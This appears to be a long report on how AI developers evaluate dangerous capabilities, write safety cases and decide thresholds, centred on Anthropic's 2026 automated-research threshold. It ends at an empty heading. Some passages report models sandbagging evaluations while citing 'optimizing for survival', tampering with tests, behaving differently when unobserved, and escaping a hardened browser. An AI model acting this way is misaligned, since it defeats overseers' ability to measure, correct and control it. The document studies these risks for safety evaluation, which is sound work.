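How well a model seems to do AI research depends partly on whether the test sets the goal. The benchmark *TasteVal* gives the model a goal, such as fine-tuning another model for a particular task, and asks it to design experiments that reach that goal. Todd (2026) explains in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that the benchmark aims to measure research taste, the ability to pick problems, design experiments and interpret the results. A model with better taste finds more efficient experiments, so it needs less compute to reach the same performance. TasteVal scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026.

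METR's June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 included a more open-ended research task, on which the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

A model can make fast progress on TasteVal and still make poor choices on METR's task. In TasteVal, the model starts with a goal and a way to measure progress, and has to search efficiently. In METR's task, the model also had to decide which measures of success mattered.

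A model could therefore make researchers much faster long before it could replace them. TasteVal is more relevant if a company's threshold is about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's task is more relevant if the threshold is full automation, although one task is weak evidence.

### Tests built by AI

The optimistic view is that better models will also provide the labor to build better tests. Much of that labor is programming. METR reports that agents already complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when the result is easy to check. Agents can write the code for a test environment, repair broken tasks and search thousands of runs for cheating. As a small example, AI wrote practically all of the code for ErnestScribbler's check of METR's trend. If this continues, the supply of tests could grow along with models' abilities.

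The savings depend on how much of the work AI can take over. Suppose a new test takes 100 days of work, with 60 for programming and 40 for choosing the tasks, checking that they measure the right thing and timing people on them. If AI made the programming ten times faster, the whole job would still take 46 days. Speeding up the programming further would save at most six more days.

A model can produce any number of hard questions, but designing an evaluation also requires knowing whether a high score would mean danger. In METR's November results, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although a year's progress had brought the best model close to producing one that was. Todd expects such gaps to close soon. He argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, and points to a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research on which models rate conceptual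 arguments. If its trend continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

Even if Todd is right, the help may come too late for one of the main dangers, automated AI research. Designing a good evaluation is itself AI research, so a model that can do it reliably may be close to the threshold the evaluation is meant to detect. The timing is better for biology and cybersecurity, where a model could become good at building tests without first becoming dangerous in those fields.

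A model that builds tests for its own successors also has to be trustworthy. It might share their blind spots and leave out the tasks they would fail, or it might weaken a test on purpose. METR has begun studying how well models can tamper with evaluations. Until evaluators can rule out such tampering, people have to check the AI's work, for instance by giving each new test to a model with a known dangerous ability and confirming that the test detects that ability. Few people are qualified to do this, and most of them are specialists who would otherwise design the tests.

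## Deciding when tests cannot rule a danger out

A developer that cannot show that a model is harmless still has to decide whether to release it, and with what protections. For some years the usual justification for a release was that the model did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how that justification was quickly weakening. One test of biology skills came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Lawrence Chan of METR explained that developers would have to stop arguing that a model cannot do dangerous things and start arguing that it cannot do them while people watch it very closely.

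### Three arguments that a model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three arguments a developer could make about an AI model.

| Argument | Claim | What the developer has to show | How it can fail |
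|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the harm, even without safeguards | The tests cover the ways to cause harm, and evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Better elicitation reveals the ability |
| Control | The model cannot do the harm with its safeguards in place | Neither users nor the model can get past the safeguards | Someone finds a way around them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could do the harm but consistently behaves well | Good behavior in tests carries over to real use | The model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is checking |

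Goemans and colleagues worked out the inability argument in detail for cyberattacks. The developer starts with the easiest ways for a model to contribute to serious harm, such as helping a technical person with no hacking expertise attack critical infrastructure. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones. The developer then chooses tasks to stand in for the attack and gives evidence that they are good substitutes. Finally, it shows that the model does not make the person as capable as a more skilled attacker, such as a cybersecurity apprentice.

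This works for familiar kinds of attack, but nobody can list in advance the new kinds that AI might make possible. Goemans and colleagues would have the developer watch for new kinds after release and revise the safety case if any appear, so even a good inability argument relies partly on monitoring.

With a control argument, the developer no longer needs to know exactly what the model can do, but its safeguards have to hold against an opponent trying to defeat them. A single new jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) can undo the argument. If the opponent is the model itself, evaluators assume that it is trying to defeat the safeguards and test whether it succeeds. In an interview with Transformer, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research compared this to how banks expect to employ a few dishonest tellers and so make it hard for any teller to steal.

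*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments and need other kinds of argument once their models crossed dangerous thresholds. Shlegeris expected inability arguments to fail within about a year. For biological weapons, the leading developers stopped relying on them within months.

### What a low score proves

A low score supports an inability argument only if several other things are true. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind claims about an existing model:

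- Evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. A company that tested for help with viruses but forgot about toxins would not meet this condition.
- A model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous task either. This is false if there is another route to the harm that does not require the tested skill.
- Evaluators have brought out the model's abilities well enough.

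Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three for misuse. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets a similar standard, that the company's red team must be about as good as the bad actors at finding ways to cause harm. The team can have advantages that most attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the means to train it further. But anyone who steals the weights gets the same advantages, so even a claim about what a model cannot do depends partly on security.

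The assumptions are much harder to justify when a model might act on its own. Evaluators would then have to bring out nearly all of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that they have. The model might find a method that no human would consider, or it might do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety testing document released with that model, reports a mild case of the second problem. Apollo Research found that the model sometimes gave deliberately poor answers to questions on subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment.

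Claims about future models depend on the same three assumptions, applied to abilities that do not exist yet, and on four others. The warning signs must be real prerequisites for the dangerous ability, and they must appear early enough for someone to act. Evaluators must also track everything that makes models more capable, including data and training methods as well as computing power. Finally, evaluators' forecasts must be accurate, and in 2024 no forecaster had the track record to show that.

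Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If the justifications are inadequate, they want development to stop. They also believe that several of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would halt all frontier development. Even without a halt, publication would let reviewers ask whether the elicitation was good enough, which is more productive than asking whether a score of 40% sounds alarming.

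### Precautionary classification

In 2025 developers began to treat some models as though they had crossed a threshold because tests could not show that the models were below it. Anthropic said its policy required stricter protections for any model it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

Anthropic decided to use stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model would need them. It had judged the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 safe to release with ordinary protections, but that model had improved on some weapons-related tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the stricter protections ready before they became necessary and expected the first version of them to have flaws that would take time to fix.

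Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside red teamers reported that it was qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic released it with the protections in May 2025 while still determining whether it had crossed the threshold, and said it might remove them if it had not. Anthropic did not apply the same precaution to Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less and which it judged was not close to the threshold.

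OpenAI faced the same doubt two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the company's High threshold. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway because its previous models had already been close to that threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor, but OpenAI believed that a series of them could push a model past it.

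The test results were mixed. The biosecurity organization SecureBio asked ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, and ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3. The two models did about equally well on tasks where searching helped little. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said that, despite the uncertainty, releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

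For cybersecurity, OpenAI used a more explicit rule. It studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold, a score that warns of possible danger. Earlier models had missed at least one threshold, but in February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex reached all of them. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

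OpenAI described strong results on all the tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defenses of a hardened target. The security lab Irregular found that the model could not complete any scenario in a test of planning and carrying out long attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High classification "a conservative deployment posture". OpenAI treated the remaining doubt about the model's capability as a reason to add safeguards.

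The same kind of doubt arose one level higher in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model Astra. Because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

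Further tests settled the question in less than a month. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than the company's previous model, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). If the company had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have worked with a Critical model under the old ones for more than three weeks.

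Inability arguments have lasted longer for AI research. In February, OpenAI could rule out High capability in self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex. By November, it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in that category too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### How good a test has to be

Suppose a dangerous model would cause 50 units of harm. Safeguards would prevent 80% of that harm, or 40 units, but have drawbacks equivalent to 1 unit of harm. They are worth using if the model has more than a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of being dangerous.

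Before testing, the company estimates a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. Its test wrongly flags 10% of safe models. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe, and the test would clear 720 of the safe ones. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous models, it clears the other 40. A model with a clean result then has a 40 in 760 chance of being dangerous, or 5.3%, so the company should keep the safeguards. If the test catches 95%, it clears only 10 dangerous models. The chance falls to 10 in 730, or 1.4%, and the company can drop the safeguards.

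The table adds two other catch rates, and a second case in which the harm would be ten times as large.

| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a clean result | Decision if harm is 50 | Decision if harm is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.3% | Keep safeguards | Keep safeguards |
| 90% | 2.7% | Keep safeguards | Keep safeguards |
| 95% | 1.4% | Drop safeguards | Keep safeguards |
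| 99% | 0.3% | Drop safeguards | Keep safeguards |

If the harm is 50, the test has to catch about 91% of dangerous models before a clean result can change the decision. If the harm is 500, even 99% is not quite enough. So a company with cheap safeguards against the largest catastrophes should usually keep them whatever the test finds.

The catch rate depends heavily on elicitation, because a test misses a dangerous model when evaluators fail to bring out its ability. Reducing false alarms helps much less. If the test caught 80% of dangerous models and never flagged a safe one, a clean result would still leave a 4.8% chance of danger. A second test that also caught 80%, with errors independent of the first test's, would cut the chance to 1.2%. But if both tests used the same weak tools, they would tend to miss the same models, and the second clean result would add little evidence of safety.

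A test can miss an ability when the model refuses to answer. On one OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions, and its score appeared to dip. OpenAI therefore counts such responses as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This keeps refusals from hiding a dangerous ability, but it also produces more false alarms.

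Nobody knows the catch rate of a real test very precisely, because companies have few models they know to be dangerous. A company that cannot show that its rate is high enough should keep the safeguards, but only while they cause little loss. If the loss is 5 units, as it might be when the safeguards block nearly all questions about biology, the break-even chance rises to 12.5%. Even the test that catches 80% would then be good enough to justify dropping them.

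### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's models reached what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where passing the quick tests showed neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Anthropic had a similar problem with automated AI research, where it said ruling out its threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult".

In the example above, a 5.3% chance of danger is enough to justify cheap safeguards inside one company. It is a much weaker reason to ask competitors to accept the same costs, or to ask a government to impose them.

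Fixed thresholds also created a bad incentive. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. The more ambiguous the evidence, the easier it would have been to give in to that incentive.

Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, still has capability thresholds but relies less on tests and protections specified in advance. It recommends that developers whose models reach certain thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Developers can use the best evidence available at the time, so the argument can still hold when a particular test saturates. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports how its models' abilities, the threat models and the safeguards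 fit together.

Anthropic says it will try to advance this industry-wide recommendation but does not promise to meet it alone. In the same revision, the company withdrew its commitment to pause.

### Who judges the argument

A company that writes its own argument can emphasize the evidence that favors release. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

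Anthropic promised to appoint external reviewers who know AI safety research, have an incentive to be candid and have no major conflicts of interest. They would see the Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish a review of the company's reasoning and decisions. In February 2026 none of Anthropic's models was capable enough to require this, but the company was already running pilots. Anthropic also has internal checks. For example, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the report if the company justifies a decision partly by how little risk the decision adds to what already exists.

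Williams and Freund thought the conditions for mandatory review were too narrow, because they covered only highly capable models whose reports had significant redactions. Anthropic argued that broader review was not feasible because there were no well-established organizations to do it. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create such organizations by committing to work with them. That seems right, because few people will start one without some assurance that it will have reports to review.

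The older policies also left a lot to Anthropic, which chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. But when a company commits to a test in advance, outsiders can at least see whether it changes the standard after a bad result. A written argument can keep some of this protection if the company states beforehand what evidence would defeat it. Goemans and colleagues recommend including such "defeaters" in every safety case.

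OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex suggests how a company could use both fixed tests and flexible arguments. Once the model reached the canary scores, OpenAI added safeguards without first having to establish that the danger was real. A company could use fixed scores to decide when to add safeguards, and require a strong argument, checked by outsiders, before removing them.

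## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in 2026

Anthropic spent much of 2026 trying to determine whether AI was speeding up its research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. Its evidence was less definite than the three test scores OpenAI used to classify GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity, because Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast the whole company is improving its models, which no test of a single model can measure. In February it judged that its newest model was below the threshold then in force. In November it announced that the company had met the current threshold, a day after stating that its newest model had not.

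### What counts as crossing the threshold

Under the policy in force since July, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In one, its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within five times what the staff cost. If the research staff cost $500 million a year, for example, models that could do all their work for $2 billion a year would meet the threshold.

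The other case is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI's aggregate capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The new rate is double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
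- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example from the section on testing schedules, compute and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain per year, which makes a ninefold gain together. Doubling that pace produces an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one, because the second year's worth of progress multiplies the gain by nine again.

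Doubling the pace of progress is also much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. The policy's February wording, about compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, could have meant either, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the difference. Suppose compute keeps growing threefold a year. Fitting two years' progress, an 81-fold gain, into one year would then require algorithms to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling its pace takes nine times as much labor.

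In the same simple model, AI that doubled researchers' output would make algorithmic progress 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. Cotra thinks the labor needed for a sustained doubling is now perhaps ten times the old amount, because faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner. That figure is very uncertain, but it shows why a company could find its staff twice as productive and still be far below the threshold.

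### The staff survey

In February, Anthropic was still using an older threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out took more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It was therefore doing some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, without having to settle whether the model had crossed it.

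In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. The argument relied heavily on a survey of employees who had used the model. In a May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR thought the survey was weak evidence because few people had answered it, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one answer would be 5% of the result.

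METR's most important objection would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had argued mainly that its model could not fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research while people still did part of the work. Asking employees whether a model could replace them would not reveal such a speedup.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Since Opus 4.6 came out, METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer in February, but part of the evidence for it came later, from other people.

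METR recommended a larger survey with better questions, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress. METR assessed Anthropic's planned changes to the public report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The review notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

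### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August used a revised threshold, so the company was answering a slightly different question than in February. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

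Anthropic was less certain in the private version it gave METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

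In Anthropic's ninefold example, progress at 1.97 times the normal rate would bring a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to reliably distinguish the two gains. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because someone who read only the public version could have imagined a speed-up of 1.3.

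Anthropic could fairly reply that it believed the true figure was below 2, but a best guess doesn't show how likely it is to be wrong. If a company thinks there is a 40% chance that it has crossed a threshold, it can truthfully write that it probably has not, yet 40% may be more than enough to justify extra precautions. It would be more informative to publish the central estimate, the range and the chance that the threshold has been crossed. The company could also decide in advance how high that chance must be before it acts, so that it can't choose its response after seeing a figure like 1.97.

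METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15, the date the August report covered, posed low catastrophic risks, but it considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

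This second opinion came 113 days after the date in question. At the doubled rate in Anthropic's example, effective compute would have grown almost fourfold in that time. Under the company's 2024 policy, a fourfold rise required new tests.

### METR's measurements

On the same day, METR published its own assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

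The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data alone give little reason to prefer 1.9.

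The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. If the difference lies in tuning, the lower figure may reflect the other companies' models more than Anthropic's progress.

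Unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. Public models alone could support the argument that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that this argument is hard to defend once the internal models are included, and that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Outsiders who track only public releases would have had weaker evidence and received it later.

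METR's overall estimate, about twice the earlier pace, also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team accepted the estimate, but only for well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted that restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and its informed guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

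### How the figures fit the policy

The table compares METR's findings, and one of Anthropic's own, with each part of the threshold.

| Part of the threshold | Evidence by November 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Models can replace the research staff | Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 does not seem close | No |
| Progress has doubled | 1.9 times on AECI, or 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions | Too close to tell |
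| The doubling is in aggregate capabilities | Strongest for tasks with clear answers | Unclear |
| It is double the fastest earlier pace without much AI help | METR compared it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | Depends on the baseline |
| Automation is plausibly a substantial cause | About 80% of the acceleration, by METR's guess | Yes |
| Continued progress would bring more acceleration | METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year | Probably |

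The automation condition is the easiest to meet, because it requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause of the acceleration. Even if METR's guess were far too high and AI caused only half the acceleration, the condition would probably hold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding about bottlenecks, but outsiders cannot judge how strong the finding is because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

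The choice of baseline matters much more. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and a slow baseline makes later progress look faster. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest extended progress, not the average. If Anthropic's best three generations had improved 20% faster than the average for METR's period, progress at 1.9 times that average would be only about 1.6 times as fast as progress over those three generations.

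The pace of progress in late 2025 could also raise the baseline. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025. If that faster pace lasted for three generations of models, it might count as the fastest progress without significant AI help. Progress in 2026 would then have to be twice as fast as in late 2025 to meet the threshold.

The policy is also ambiguous about the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. Suppose progress has doubled and AI causes 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times the old rate, perhaps because Anthropic has hired more researchers. If the expected rate includes those researchers' work, progress would need to reach 2.4 times the old rate to meet the threshold. If the expected rate is simply the old rate, the doubling is enough.

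Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public report and the policy that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. That conclusion is reasonable if the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 is the right baseline, but the stricter baselines would put the company below the threshold. Anthropic could have prevented much of this disagreement by naming the index, the models and the dates of the baseline when it wrote the policy. Choosing them after seeing the results makes it too easy to get a figure on the preferred side of the threshold of 2.

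### The missing evidence

Outsiders have trouble resolving these questions because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, gave much the same reason, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

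The concern about other developers has merit, because a report that explained to every developer how to speed up its research could increase the risk it was meant to assess. But METR could publish only its conclusions and part of its reasoning, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Those forecasts became more important five days later, when Anthropic announced a decision that depended on what it expected those models to do.

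### Meeting the threshold by expectation

The announcement came in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. In the original filing on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that it had already missed one in this way and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner compared the versions and found that in the third, on November 10, Anthropic had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

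This is consistent with the company's November 9 statement that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, an assessment it called uncertain. That assessment concerned a single model, not where the company's research was heading. The policy allows for both judgments because Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling before it observes one.

A company that waits for clear proof will probably act too late. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and each model's score is uncertain by plus or minus 3 points. If that rate doubles, scores will be only 2.5 points above the old trend after three months, which could easily be noise. After a year they will be 10 points above it, but by then the faster research will have helped the company train several more models.

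A decision based on expectation is harder to check, though. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic could give outsiders something to check by publishing a dated forecast of its progress, such as a range for its index score in six months, without explaining the methods behind it. People would then know that the company had acted too early if the scores fell well short of the range, or that even its expectations had been too low if the scores came in well above it.

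Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for stronger security, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, and outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. It does not require Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications, and on November 30 it announced a delay in training its next model. When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, the July version was still in force.

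### Earlier signs of acceleration

Evidence from inside the research process is available sooner than benchmark trends, but it is easy to misread. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in an earlier period. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

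Employees' own estimates are even less reliable. Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to define such speed-ups more precisely and to say whether the company thought its surveys mostly captured vague impressions. It also suggested having a third party survey employees and managers.

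A company has to convert even an accurate estimate of productivity into a rate of overall progress before comparing it with the threshold. In Cotra's simple model, a fourfold increase in researchers' output would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and a twelvefold increase would make it about 2.2 times as fast, before allowing for easy discoveries running out. If employees reported a twelvefold gain when the true gain was fourfold, their error would therefore move the estimate from below the threshold to above it.

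Companies can learn which early signs to trust by recording them and comparing them with later capability scores. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 in the summer, and METR's analysis of AECI gave 1.9 in the fall. The figures agree closely, but the AECI estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so the match could be luck. Anthropic would need to repeat the comparison over several generations of models before relying on the indicator to warn of the next acceleration.

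## Keeping safeguards in step with capability

In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but some of the protections it had planned for that point were not due until 2027. A developer in this position can restrict its models, slow down or carry on. The first frontier safety policies committed developers to stopping until the safeguards were ready, but the leading companies have since weakened or dropped that commitment.

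### The main safeguards

Anthropic's misuse filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that follow written rules about what to block. When Anthropic revised the biology filter on Fable 5, it said that engineers have to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, then make the filter resist jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, staff back up the filters by monitoring past conversations, gathering intelligence on attackers, paying outsiders to find jailbreaks and responding quickly to new ones.

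Access limits determine who can use a model and which filters apply to them. A vetted biologist, for example, might be exempt from a filter that applies to the public. Access also affects monitoring, because some customers have "zero data retention" agreements under which Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, acknowledges that offering these agreements to everyone would make misuse much harder for the company to detect.

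Securing a model's weights keeps thieves from running the model without filters. How strong that security must be depends on the threat. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this.

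Safe test environments matter most when the other protections are off. Evaluators often remove a model's filters to find out what it can do, which leaves only the isolation of the test environment and the people monitoring it to prevent harm.

### How the demands rise with capability

For each of its four thresholds, Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low.

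| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through use or theft of the model |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and warn policymakers about the likeliest routes | Show the same for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
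| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, behavior and monitoring | Show that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Finish ambitious security projects, record and analyze all critical AI development, test alignment and improve red-teaming | Show that even teams backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

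The two standards are similar in the first row and very different in the last. Anthropic expects to continuously meet the industry standard for known weapons. For automated research, the industry standard includes controls that even the chief executive could not bypass. Developers would also have to consider whether their models had manipulated the safety evidence, since by then the models might be doing much of the research behind it.

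RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers, according to Williams and Freund. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable attackers, roughly those to which a state assigns its best people, as opposed to its routine hacking. RAND expects that reaching SL5 would take help from national security agencies.

Anthropic does not report meeting SL4, and Williams and Freund name no developer that does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that in August Anthropic was still at ASL-3 for weight security and treated nation-states as out of scope. By then it was using an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Its weight security had therefore stayed at the level introduced in May 2025 through several generations of models.

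A developer can also close a gap by changing the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" the people making them. Since May 2026 it has covered only models that can stand in for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give significant help to the relevant attackers, so they might have met the old threshold, but they do not meet the new one. The company said the new wording tracks the threat better, and it may be right.

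### Eleven months without biological filters

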